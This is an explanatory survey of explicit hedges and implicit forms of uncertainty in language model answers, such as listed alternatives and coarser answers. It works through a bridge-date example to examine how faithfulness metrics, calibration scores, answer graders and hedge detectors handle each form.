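# Explicit and implicit expression of uncertainty in language model outputs

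## What counts as explicit and as implicit uncertainty

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce false answers that read as fluently as their true ones, so researchers want the text itself to show when an answer is uncertain. The text can show this explicitly, by attaching a signal of doubt to a claim ("I think it was 1908"), or implicitly, by making a less specific claim ("either 1908 or 1912", "early in the century"). Most research has dealt with explicit signals, and the usual scoring methods developed around them.

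An invented case makes the forms easier to compare. Suppose someone puts the same question to a model twenty times: in what year did a certain bridge open? Twelve answers give 1908, six give 1912 and two give 1920. A user who asks only once might get any of these replies:

| Form | Reply | How many of the twenty answers fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "1908" | 12 |
| Hedged | "I think it was 1908" | 12 |
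| Numerical | "1908, and I am 60% sure" | 12 |
| Listed | "1908 or 1912" | 18 |
| Coarser | "Early in the twentieth century" | 20 |
| Mixed | "Most likely 1908, possibly 1912" | 12 for 1908, 6 for 1912 |

The plain, hedged and numerical replies are right only if the bridge opened in 1908. The listed reply is also right if it opened in 1912. The coarser reply is right for all three years, but it is of little use to a reader who needs the exact year.

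### A footnote about "either x or y"

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measure whether the wording of an answer matches how consistently a model gives that answer. They note in a footnote that uncertainty can be expressed explicitly, through hedging expressions, or implicitly, for instance by giving alternatives ("either x or y"). They study only the explicit kind. In their limitations section, they list implicit uncertainty among the complications that will matter more once models can handle simple cases.

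The experiment does not fully keep to this restriction, because it includes implicit forms of uncertainty without defining them. In one of the four prompts they tested, they tell the model to give a less specific answer wherever it is uncertain of the details. They also used a judge model, a language model that reads answers and scores them. Its instructions include a sample answer that places an event in "either the first or second episode" of a television season, and the judge has to split that answer into two separate claims.

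Later work has kept the emphasis on hedges. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) adopts the same framework and defines linguistic uncertainty as the confidence that a response expresses in words. This definition could cover a list of alternatives, but the paper's examples are "I am 90% sure" and "I might be mistaken". In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) built a dataset in seven languages by having GPT-5 mini reword the correct answer to each question many times, with a different expression of confidence each time. Because each rewording starts from a single correct answer, the dataset is unlikely to include replies that name two possible answers.

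### Hedges in linguistics

The word "hedge" came to this research from linguistics, where it first had a rather different meaning. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, applied it to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Lakoff was studying membership in categories. People treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a chicken, and a chicken as a better example than a penguin, and Lakoff concluded that sentences about such categories are true to a degree. The hedge "sort of" is sensitive to these degrees. "A penguin is sort of a bird" sounds true or close to it, while "a robin is sort of a bird" sounds false because a robin is fully a bird.

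George Lakoff's list of hedges includes "roughly", "technically", "often" and "very", although "very" doesn't make a speaker sound unsure. "I think" appears only late in the paper, where he credits the linguist Robin Lakoff with observing that "I suppose", "I guess" and "I think" turn "Harry is coming" into a hedged assertion.

Research on language models has made that passing observation central to the concept. Terranova and colleagues, for example, adopt the linguist Bruce Fraser's idea that hedges let speakers adjust how firmly they commit to a statement. Many papers call such words epistemic markers, where "epistemic" just means "related to knowledge". The older sense of hedging is still in use, sometimes in the same sentence as the newer one. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) gives "somewhat" and "possibly" as examples of hedging language, although "possibly" concerns the speaker's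 confidence and "somewhat" the degree of the thing described. A table in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) lists "often" and "many" alongside "might" and "probably".

### Why "or" suggests that the speaker does not know

Readers take "1908 or 1912" as a sign of doubt, even though it contains no word of doubt. The standard explanation comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *The Causal Theory of Perception* (1961), he considered a man who says, "My wife is either in the kitchen or in the bedroom". A hearer would normally conclude that the man does not know which room she is in. Grice argued that this conclusion is not part of the meaning of "or", because the sentence would still be true if the man knew she was in the kitchen, though he would be giving less information than he could.

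Grice traced the conclusion to a general expectation that people do not make a weaker statement in place of a stronger one without good reason. "She is in the kitchen" entails "she is in the kitchen or the bedroom", but not the reverse, so the either-or sentence is weaker. The obvious reason for using it is that the speaker cannot vouch for anything stronger. The inference depends on what the speaker asserts rather than on the exact wording, so "The alternatives are the kitchen and the bedroom" supports it too. The speaker can also cancel the inference. A spokesman who announces that the next conference will be in Geneva or New York may know which city it is but not be saying.

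Less specific answers work in the same way. In an example from Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), two people are planning a trip through France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France", though both know that they need the town to plan the trip. The reply makes sense if the speaker could not follow both the rule to give enough information for the purpose and the rule to avoid claims without adequate evidence. The hearer therefore concludes that the speaker does not know the town.

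In *Implicating in semi-cooperative contexts*, Marty, Romoli and colleagues give the modern version of the argument about "or". Its steps also apply to the bridge example, where a speaker asserts "1908 or 1912".

- If the speaker believed 1908, "1908" would have been the more informative thing to assert, so the speaker does not believe it. The same goes for 1912.
- The speaker cannot believe that 1908 is wrong either. Anyone who accepts "1908 or 1912" and rejects 1908 must believe 1912, and the reader has already excluded that. The same reasoning applies to 1912.

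The reader infers that the speaker has not settled on either 1908 or 1912 and has not ruled out either year.

All of this assumes that the speaker is trying to share what they know. Marty and colleagues recall Grice's treasure hunt, in which the organiser can say that the prize is in the garden or the attic without anyone thinking the organiser has forgotten where it is. The assumption can fail for a language model too. If a user asks for two candidate years, the model may list two simply because it was asked to, so the list is poor evidence of doubt. Even when the assumption holds, the reader learns only that both years are possible, not that the split is twelve to six. Conveying some of that split requires hedges, as in "Most likely 1908, possibly 1912".

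### A working test

In most cases, an expression of uncertainty is explicit if deleting it leaves the claim the same, and implicit if deleting it changes the claim. Without "I think", the hedged reply still gives 1908 as the opening year. Without "or 1912", the listed reply becomes a narrower claim, which can be false where the original was true. A coarser answer has no single word to delete, but replacing "early in the twentieth century" with any one year narrows the claim in the same way. The mixed reply contains both kinds of expression, since deleting "most likely" and "possibly" leaves a list, and deleting "possibly 1912" leaves a hedged answer.

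The test depends on a convention about what the claim is. Strictly speaking, "it might have been 1908" is not false if the bridge opened in 1912, so deleting "might" does change what would refute the sentence. The convention in measurement is to ignore this change and treat the claim as the sentence without the hedge. In one of the sample answers that Yona and colleagues wrote for their judge model, an event "may be" in a certain episode. The extracted claim is that it is in that episode, and the doubt is scored separately.

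Applying the test consistently changes the classification of several words that appear in lists of hedges. If a bridge opened in 1907, "roughly 1908" is a correct answer for its opening year and "1908" is not, so "roughly" makes the answer less precise. "Students often use smartphones" makes a more limited claim than "Students use smartphones".

Other phrases are harder to classify. Yona and colleagues print several answers that became hedged under their prompts, and two of them begin "As of my last update". In an answer about a football team's latest quarter-final appearance, that phrase changes the claim by limiting the period it covers. In an answer about the year an old bridge opened, it would not limit the claim, and a reader could only take it as a hedge. Lists can also be hard to classify. Another of the printed answers credits a song to two producers joined by "and", which asserts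 both names without expressing doubt about either, whereas "or" would have expressed doubt.

### Ambiguous questions

Sometimes a model is uncertain about what the question means. Asked when the first Harry Potter film came out, it might reply, "If you mean the global premiere date, the answer is 4 November 2001". Yona and colleagues offer this as a good way to handle a question with more than one reading. Under the deletion test, the condition is part of the claim, because without it the date would apply to any kind of release, so the reply counts as implicit. Yet the model may be entirely consistent about the premiere date and every other release date.

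Model uncertainty means the model lacks a settled answer to a clear question, whereas ambiguity means the question has several readings, each of which may have a settled answer. Both can produce the same mix of answers. If the town replaced its 1908 bridge in 1912, the twelve answers of 1908 and the six of 1912 might all be right, but about different bridges, and counting answers would not reveal this. A reply of "1908 for the original, 1912 for the replacement" would then list two years without expressing uncertainty.

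Yona and colleagues wanted to study model uncertainty alone, so they tried to remove ambiguous questions. For Natural Questions, a set of real users' queries, they relied on earlier researchers' labels. For PopQA, which consists of questions about named people and works, they used rules of thumb that they admit may be imperfect. Some ambiguity remained, as in a PopQA question about who produced "Right Now". The printed answer begins with a note that several songs and projects have that title.

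The paper calls ambiguity in the question "epistemic" uncertainty and the model's own lack of knowledge "aleatoric". This reverses common usage, though one sentence in the appendix uses the terms in the common way. The terms "ambiguity" and "model uncertainty" avoid the confusion.

### Replies that make no claim

A clarifying question such as "Which bridge do you mean?" points to ambiguity but gives no year under any reading, so there is no claim for a hedge to weaken. Abstention, which Yona and colleagues call punting, is the refusal or failure to answer. "I don't know" expresses ignorance explicitly, but it also makes no claim about the bridge. Other abstentions are less clear about the reason. Grice described speakers who opt out of a conversation's demands with a remark like "my lips are sealed", which signals unwillingness but leaves open what they know. A stock reply that sends the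 user to a search engine also leaves open what the model knows.

Researchers have not settled how to score such replies. Yona and colleagues exclude them from their results. They instruct their judge model to treat "I don't know which episode you're referring to" as a punt, so a request for clarification counts as a refusal. The exclusion affects some prompts more than others, since models punted on 1% of questions under the standard prompt and on 10% under a prompt that asked them to hedge when uncertain. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* instead scores such replies for confidence in its benchmark. Its five annotators rated "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance" between 25 and 45 out of 100, although the reply names no date to be confident in.

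### Intrinsic confidence, faithfulness and calibration

The spread of the twenty answers about the bridge is evidence of uncertainty but does not express it, because a user who asks once and reads "1908" does not see the eight answers that differ. Terranova and colleagues therefore treat an answer's frequency across samples, a hedge in a reply, and a number in a reply as separate signals.

Researchers compare a model's wording with how much its answers vary. Intrinsic confidence is how consistently the model's answers support a claim when it is asked the same question many times. If 12 of 20 answers are "1908", its intrinsic confidence in that date is 0.6. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on the reply. Faithfulness is how closely decisiveness matches intrinsic confidence. In this example, a plain "1908" is unfaithful because it sounds nearly certain,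 while "I am 60% sure it was 1908" is roughly faithful. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct.

A reply can be faithful but wrong. If all twenty answers had been 1908 and the bridge had opened in 1912, a plain "1908" would have been perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues defend faithfulness with the similar case of a model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy material and repeats them consistently. Hedging those claims would improve calibration but misrepresent the model's own confidence. They add that a model unable to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones could be calibrated only by hedging everything equally, and the reader would then learn nothing about any particular answer. Both arguments are good reasons to measure faithfulness,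 but they are less helpful to a user who wants to know when the bridge opened, because a faithful reply is a good guide to the year only if the model's consistency is.

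## How the metrics treat hedges, alternatives and coarser answers

Hedged replies are easy to score with the standard formulas, but lists of alternatives and coarser answers are harder to score. The score for a list depends on how many claims a judge model counts in it. When a reply is only less specific, the most widely used summary score barely changes.

### Formulas for faithfulness

Yona and colleagues begin by splitting a reply into single claims, or assertions. For a reply R to a question Q, the decisiveness of an assertion A is the reader's estimate:

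dec(A) = Pr(A is true, given R and Q)

To estimate intrinsic confidence, they ask the model the same question k more times (20 in their experiments) and count the answers that contradict the assertion:

conf(A) = 1 − (number of answers that contradict A) / k

The faithfulness of a reply depends on the average gap between these two numbers:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |dec(A) − conf(A)| over all assertions in the reply

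A reply scores 1 when the confidence expressed in each claim exactly matches how consistent the model is on that claim. Expressing too much confidence lowers the score as much as expressing too little by the same amount.

There are two ways to average these scores over a set of questions. The first is the plain mean, called mean faithful generation (MFG). It depends too heavily on how consistent a model is. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1 and its MFG equals its mean confidence, so a more consistent model gets a higher score without expressing any uncertainty.

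Yona and colleagues therefore prefer conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort the replies into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness scores within each bin, then average the ten results. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, define the bins as 0 to 0.1, above 0.1 to 0.2, and so on up to 1, and assign a reply with several assertions to a bin by the average confidence of those assertions. Because every bin has equal weight, a few answers in a sparse bin can strongly affect the score. If 700 answers fall in the top bin and seven in the bottom bin, each of the seven counts a hundred times as much as each of the 700.

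### Scores for the bridge replies

In the bridge example, the model gave 1908 twelve times, 1912 six times and 1920 twice. The replies' scores below use those twenty answers as the comparison sample.

| Reply | How the judge reads it | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1908" | One claim | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| "I think it was 1908" | One claim | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
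| "1908, and I am 60% sure" | One claim | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| "1908 or 1912" | One decisive claim | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| "1908 or 1912" | Two claims at even odds | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.85 |
| "1908 or 1912" | Two decisive claims | 1 and 1 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.45 |
| "Early in the twentieth century" | One decisive claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "Most likely 1908, possibly 1912" | Two hedged claims | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 1.00 |

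The decisiveness value of 0.8 for "I think" comes from a sample answer in Yona and colleagues' instructions to their judge model. The other values are assumptions about how a reader would interpret each reply.

The list "1908 or 1912" has three possible scores, depending on how it is read. As one claim, it conflicts only with the two answers of 1920, so its confidence is 0.9 and its gap is 0.1. As two claims at even odds, it has gaps of 0.1 for 1908 and 0.2 for 1912, which average 0.15. As two decisive claims, it has gaps of 0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.55. The list's gap can therefore be as much as 0.30 smaller than the plain answer's or 0.15 larger.

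The definition of decisiveness rules out the last reading, because a bridge opens only once and nobody who reads "1908 or 1912" would consider both years nearly certain. The definition leaves open which of the other two readings is right, because it does not specify whether an either-or sentence contains one assertion or two. Yona and colleagues settle this with an example in which their judge has to extract two claims from "either the first or second episode", and these claims get a decisiveness of 0.5.

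*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) changes this procedure in a way that could bring back the third reading. It uses one prompt to extract assertions and another to score decisiveness. The first prompt splits the either-or sentence in the same way. With the second, a judge rates how assertive the language is, paying special attention to hedging words. "1908 or 1912" contains no hedging words, so the judge could reasonably rate it close to 1. Both claims would then count as decisive, and the list would score 0.45.

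Longer lists widen the difference. "1908, 1912 or 1920" scores 1.00 as one claim, because it covers all twenty answers, but 0.33 as three decisive claims. The formula also has no term for how informative a reply is, so "Some time in the last thousand years" would score 1.00 too.

### Why cMFG cannot reward an unhedged list read as one claim

When decisiveness is 1, the faithfulness formula reduces to intrinsic confidence, so decisive replies score about 0.6 in the bin around 0.6 and about 0.9 in the bin around 0.9. Changing "1908" to "1908 or 1912" moves the reply from the first bin to the second, where it scores the same as any other decisive reply. As long as all ten bins contain some replies, the average over the bins stays at about 0.5. MFG rises from 0.60 to 0.90 for this question, but cMFG is meant to remove this effect of confidence.

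The same reasoning applies to coarser answers, and it changes the meaning of one of Yona and colleagues' results. They tested their "Granularity" prompt, which asks for less specific answers, on five models (three versions of Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) with questions from PopQA and Natural Questions. The cMFG scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.54, and the prompt did not score higher than the standard one in any of the ten combinations of model and dataset.

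The cMFG scores under the Granularity prompt would have been about 0.5 even if every model had followed the instruction perfectly. Yona and colleagues report that only the two prompts that asked for hedges reduced decisiveness, so the answers under the Granularity prompt remained decisive. If the models had succeeded, their mean confidence would have risen, but cMFG removes the effect of mean confidence. The scores are therefore not evidence that coarser answers are a poor way to express uncertainty, or that the models failed to give them.

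The differences among scores between 0.51 and 0.54 also mean little. With twenty samples, confidence can only take values in steps of 0.05. Under the bin edges that Eikema and colleagues give, a model that never hedges can score from about 0.50 to 0.55, depending on where its answers fall within each bin.

Suppose the judge instead reads a list as two claims at even odds. If the comparison answers each name a single year, the confidences of two different years cannot add up to more than 1, so their average cannot exceed 0.5 and these lists fall in the bottom five bins. The bridge list has an average confidence of 0.45 and scores 0.85, while a single decisive answer in the same bin would score about 0.45. Whether cMFG can reward listing alternatives therefore depends on how the judge is instructed to read a list.

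### What a score of 0.5 means

Yona and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 as a baseline, which they say a model reaches either by always answering decisively or by choosing a random level of decisiveness. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* states more broadly that 0.5 corresponds to decisiveness that is independent of confidence. Eikema and colleagues call 0.5 the worst case and describe it in similar terms. This description is correct for a model that never hedges, but too broad for other strategies.

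Suppose a model words every answer so that it sounds d likely to be true, whatever its confidence. For an answer with confidence v, the gap is the distance between d and v. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, answers with v below d contribute d²/2 to the average gap, and answers with v above d contribute (1 − d)²/2. The score is therefore:

cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

| Decisiveness of every answer | cMFG |
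|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model could thus score 0.75 by putting "there is an even chance that" before every statement, and its readers would learn nothing about which answers to trust. Random decisiveness also scores above 0.5 in most cases. If the model picks each level uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is one third, the average distance between two random points on a line of length 1, so the score is about 0.67. It falls to 0.5 only if the model chooses at random between the two extremes, complete certainty and complete disbelief. A strategy unrelated to confidence can score anything from 0.5 to 0.75.

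This makes moderate scores hard to interpret. The highest score in Yona and colleagues' experiments was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on PopQA under a prompt that asked it to hedge when uncertain. A uniform hedge at 0.7 would have scored 0.71. Yona and colleagues also plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of their best combinations of model, prompt and dataset, and found only a weak correlation. That is better evidence than the cMFG score, because a uniform hedge would show no correlation. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* puts current models at 0.5 to 0.7 and concludes that their wording follows their confidence weakly, but wording that does not follow confidence could also score in that range.

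The lowest possible score for single-claim answers is about 0.25, not 0. A model would get it by sounding certain whenever its confidence was below one half, and certain that its own answer was wrong whenever its confidence was above one half. Eikema and colleagues say a score of 0 means that decisiveness is the reverse of confidence. But a model that exactly reversed the two, sounding 90% sure when its confidence was 10% and so on, would have an average gap of 0.5 and therefore score 0.5, the same as a model that never hedges.

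All these figures assume that every bin contains some answers, which may not be true in practice. Liu and colleagues report that, when the prompt did not mention uncertainty, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini both had a cMFG of 0.00 on HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise false answers. Single-claim answers could not score so low if all ten bins were filled, so some bins were probably empty.

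How researchers treat empty bins can change a score considerably. A model that never hedges and whose confidence is always above 0.5 scores about 0.75 if they leave out the five empty bins, but about 0.38 if they count them as zeros. If they leave out empty bins, a model could raise its cMFG by giving lists or coarser answers broad enough to empty the lowest bins, but the gain would come entirely from the omission of those bins.

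### When every sample is a list

The scores for the bridge replies compare each reply with twenty plain answers. If the comparison answers are lists, the estimate of intrinsic confidence can be badly wrong. Suppose the model replies "1908 or 1912" all twenty times. None of these replies contradicts "1908" or "1912", so the model's estimated confidence is 1.0 for each date, even though the two dates are incompatible.

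The faithfulness metric wrongly favors a plain answer over the list. When the list is read as two claims at even odds, it scores 0.50, as though the model had hedged two claims it was sure of. A plain "1908" scores 1.00, although the model is just as unsure of the year.

Coarser samples cause the same trouble. Twenty replies of "early in the twentieth century" count in favour of "1908" because they do not contradict it. Yona and colleagues had good reason to count contradictions, because the alternative of treating two answers as the same only if each implies the other can make a model look inconsistent when it merely adds detail. For example, "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" would be different answers to the question of where Barack Obama was born.

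Refusals have a similar effect, because the judge is instructed to treat a stock reply as contradicting nothing. If a model answers 1908 six times and 1912 three times, and refuses eleven times, its confidence in 1908 is 0.85, even though only two thirds of the nine replies that named a year gave 1908.

Liu and colleagues instead have a judge compare an assertion with each sampled reply and answer yes or no. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and confidence is one minus the average. The paper describes this as checking whether the samples support the assertion, but the question in the printed prompt is whether the assertion is "consistent" with them. The two tests can give different results when a reply lists alternatives. The assertion "1908" is consistent with the reply "1908 or 1912", even though that reply does not support 1908 over 1912.

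Eikema and colleagues count a sample as contradicting an assertion if any statement in it does. A judge that treated "1912" as a separate statement in the list would always find a contradiction with "1908". This problem rarely arose in their data because at least 98% of samples contained a single assertion.

| Rule, applied to twenty replies of "1908 or 1912" | Confidence in "1908" | Score of the list as two claims at even odds |
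|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues: no contradiction | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Liu and colleagues: judge answers yes | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Liu and colleagues: judge answers neither yes nor no | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Liu and colleagues: judge answers no | 0 | 0.50 |
| Eikema and colleagues: judge treats "1912" as a separate statement | 0 | 0.50 |

One remedy is to collect the comparison answers with a prompt that requires a single specific answer, and then score the list against them. The comparison answers would then show the twelve answers of 1908 and six of 1912 again.

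### Formulas for calibration

Calibration compares stated confidence with the truth instead of with the model's other answers. For a group of answers given with similar confidence:

calibration gap = |average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct|

Expected calibration error, or ECE, extends this to a whole dataset. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, work out the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. In cMFG, by contrast, a nearly empty bin counts as much as a full one. The Brier score, another common measure, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower values are better for both ECE and the Brier score.

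To apply these measures to the bridge example, suppose the model's beliefs match the true frequencies. Across many questions where its answers split twelve, six and two, the most common answer is then right 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%.

Some evidence suggests that this assumption can be roughly true. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer. They asked models each question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the two were about equal. The other models were less well calibrated by this measure, though their accuracy also rose with frequency. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it.

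Under the assumption, the replies score as follows.

| Reply | Grading rule | Stated confidence | Share correct | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1908" | Any | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| "1908, and I am 60% sure" | Any | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| "1908 or 1912" | Correct if either year is right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "1908 or 1912" | Lists are always wrong | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
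| "Early in the twentieth century" | Correct if it covers the right year | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hedged answer has the same gap under any of these rules, because a hedge leaves the claim unchanged. The list has a gap of 0.1 or 1.0, depending on the rule. Even under the lenient rule, the hedged answer has the smaller calibration gap, but the list has the better Brier score. The Brier score rewards claims that are more likely to be true, as well as claims whose stated confidence matches their accuracy, and "1908 or 1912" is more likely to be true than "1908".

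### How graders mark lists and coarser answers

Wei and colleagues use a prompted ChatGPT model to grade each SimpleQA answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference "in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged". An answer that gives less than the full reference answer but does not contradict it is graded as not attempted.

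The paper illustrates the rules with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, to which the answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. Neither example uses "or", but the ban on hedged contradictions suggests that a grader would probably also mark "Weghorst or van Dijk" incorrect, even though it arguably contradicts nothing in strict logic.

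*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), which studies errors that models make consistently, gives the fuller grading instructions. A reply may hedge or guess as long as it includes the full correct answer and no incorrect information. A wrong answer that begins with "I think" is still graded incorrect. If the correct answer is about 120,000, "100k" is graded incorrect, while "around 100k" and "more than 50k" are graded not attempted because they neither confirm nor contradict the correct figure. By the same reasoning, "early in the twentieth century" would be graded not attempted.

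Graders may not apply these rules consistently. When Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, the grader classified 56 answers as incorrect. Seven of those were incomplete, for example because they gave only a year when the question asked for a month and year. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, looked for such problems by grading each response ten times and inspecting the ones whose grades varied most. In one case, the question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in a department, and the reference answer was seven. The model replied that the exact number was not given but that it was "a very long time". For numerical questions, the researchers replaced the old rule about significant figures with an explicit range of acceptable answers.

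Other papers use quite different rules:

- The grader in *Cortex* (2026) has the same three marks as SimpleQA. It treats an answer as not attempted if it is too vague to make a factual claim, and as incorrect if it adds a false one.
- *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs its grader to accept any answer that "matches, implies or covers" the correct one.
- Liu and colleagues ask their judge whether the reply contains text equivalent to a correct answer.
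- Eikema and colleagues simply check whether a reference answer appears in the reply.

If the bridge opened in 1908, these rules would probably give the following marks.

| Grader | "1908 or 1912" | "Early in the twentieth century" |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| *Cortex* | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | Correct | Correct |
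| Liu and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect |
| Eikema and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect |

All five graders give "I think it was 1908" the same mark as "1908". This is sensible when researchers measure confidence separately. For instance, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* uses SimpleQA's rule that a hedged wrong answer is still wrong, and compares the marks with the confidence that the wording conveys. But on a leaderboard that reports only accuracy, hedging does not improve a model's score.

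Wei and colleagues suggest a stricter score that gives one point for a correct answer, none for an unattempted one and −p for an incorrect one. With p set at 9, a plain "1908" would score −3.0 on average in the bridge example (0.6 − 9 × 0.4), and so would any hedged version of it. The list would average zero (0.9 − 9 × 0.1) under a lenient grader but score −9 every time under a strict one. The coarser answer would score 1 if the grader accepted it, 0 if it was treated as not attempted and −9 if it was marked incorrect. An apparent result about whether models should list alternatives or be less specific may therefore depend more on the grader than on the models.

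### The case for faithfulness over calibration

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* begins its case for faithfulness by building on Yona and colleagues' point that a model can be calibrated by hedging every answer equally. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, whereas faithfulness compares the wording of each answer with the model's confidence in that answer.

The paper's second argument is that being faithful is more feasible for a model than separating true answers from false ones. Separating them requires information about the world that the model may not have, while being faithful requires only that it detect how confident it is and choose words to match. The paper illustrates the difficulty of separating them with a simulated model that is well calibrated and wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, the model would have to withhold 52% of its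 correct answers. If it hedged instead, it could give those answers with a suitable warning.

The feasibility argument is persuasive, but the first argument is weaker for cMFG than for individual scores. If a model's confidence is spread evenly and it hedges every answer at 0.6, its cMFG is 0.74, higher than most published scores for real models. The individual scores do show the problem, since an answer with a confidence of 0.1 scores only 0.5, but averaging hides it, much as it does with calibration. The Brier score does better here than the calibration gap. The uniform 60% hedge would score 0.24, while a model that gave 100% confidence to its right answers and 0% to its wrong ones would score 0.

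The main objection to faithfulness remains that a faithful model can be confidently wrong. Eikema and colleagues, who train models to hedge in line with their own consistency, acknowledge this limitation of their method. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* calls such errors "honest mistakes" and says that only more knowledge can remove them.

The objection is more serious if training can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. The paper cites evidence that the training applied after a model has learned from raw text tends to make it overconfident. If such training led the model in the bridge example to answer 1908 every time, the faithfulness of a plain "1908" would rise from 0.60 to 1.00, even though the model had learned nothing about the bridge. The paper lists preserving a model's original uncertainty as an unsolved problem.

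Calibration compares how sure an answer sounds with how often such answers are right. The difference cannot be larger than the gap between wording and consistency, which faithfulness measures, plus the gap between consistency and accuracy. If the second gap is small, as it was for o1-preview on SimpleQA, a faithful model is also well calibrated, but if it is large, faithful wording conveys the model's misplaced confidence to the reader. The two gaps can also cancel out. For example, a model that gives the same answer 90% of the time, is right 60% of the time and expresses 60% confidence is calibrated but unfaithful.

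Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the two gaps often vary separately. For each of 16 models, they correlated cMFG with ECE and with the Brier score across datasets. They describe the correlations as weak to moderate, and half of the 32 are smaller than 0.25. These correlations do not show whether faithful wording is well calibrated, because Liu and colleagues computed ECE and the Brier score from intrinsic confidence, not wording. For the three 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Tulu 3, the correlation between cMFG and ECE was between 0.46 and 0.58. Since a higher ECE means worse calibration, these models' wording tended to match their consistency more closely on datasets where consistency predicted correctness less well.

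## How hedges and implicit forms are detected

Before anyone can score a reply for faithfulness or calibration, a tool has to measure how much doubt it expresses. Current tools find hedges accurately in simple sentences, but their ratings of how much doubt a hedge conveys match human ratings only moderately well. For implicit forms, software can usually determine how exact a date or place is. Other answers are harder to rank by exactness, and the tools can fail completely on a list of alternatives.

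### Word lists

The simplest detector counts words from a fixed list. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used one to study how four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) explained their verdicts on personal conflicts posted to Reddit. It works as follows:

1. Count the words in the explanation, and skip it if there are fewer than 20.
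2. Count the hedges: any word beginning with "seem" or "appear", plus "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain".
3. Count seven words that signal confidence, such as "clearly" and "definitely".
4. Ignore any of these words if "not", "no", "never" or another negation appears among the three words before it.
5. Subtract the hedges from the confidence words and express the result per 100 words.

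A 100-word explanation with one "clearly" and three hedges would score −2.

The researchers kept the list of hedges short because longer lists pick up words that express no doubt. They considered adding "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", but found no hedges in 200 randomly chosen uses of these words. About two thirds were assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest were remarks such as "It's reasonable to feel upset". Counting the three words as hedges would have added tens of thousands of false positives in a collection of about 15 million words.

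The appendix that documents the list doesn't report its precision or recall, but some errors are easy to predict. The list omits "I think" and "I'm not sure", so the search finds no hedge in "I think it was 1908". The search also ignores capitalization, so it counts the month in "The bridge opened in May 1908" as a hedge. The negation filter stops "not clearly" from counting as confidence, but it also discards the hedge "probably" in "It was not 1912 but probably 1908", because "not" comes three words earlier.

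The score also describes a whole explanation, so it cannot show how decisive a single claim is. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not need that detail because they wanted to compare the average tone of thousands of explanations. They warn that the words they chose may not suit other subjects.

### Extracting hedges with a judge model

A judge model can recognise hedges that are missing from a predefined list. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, split each reply into sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then lists the hedges in each sentence, leaving out topic-specific wording so that each phrase could appear in a sentence about something else. A second prompt merges variants such as "possible" and "possibly" but keeps "probably" and "possibly" separate. Liu and Cohan discard sentences with more than one hedge and put sentences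 with none in a separate category.

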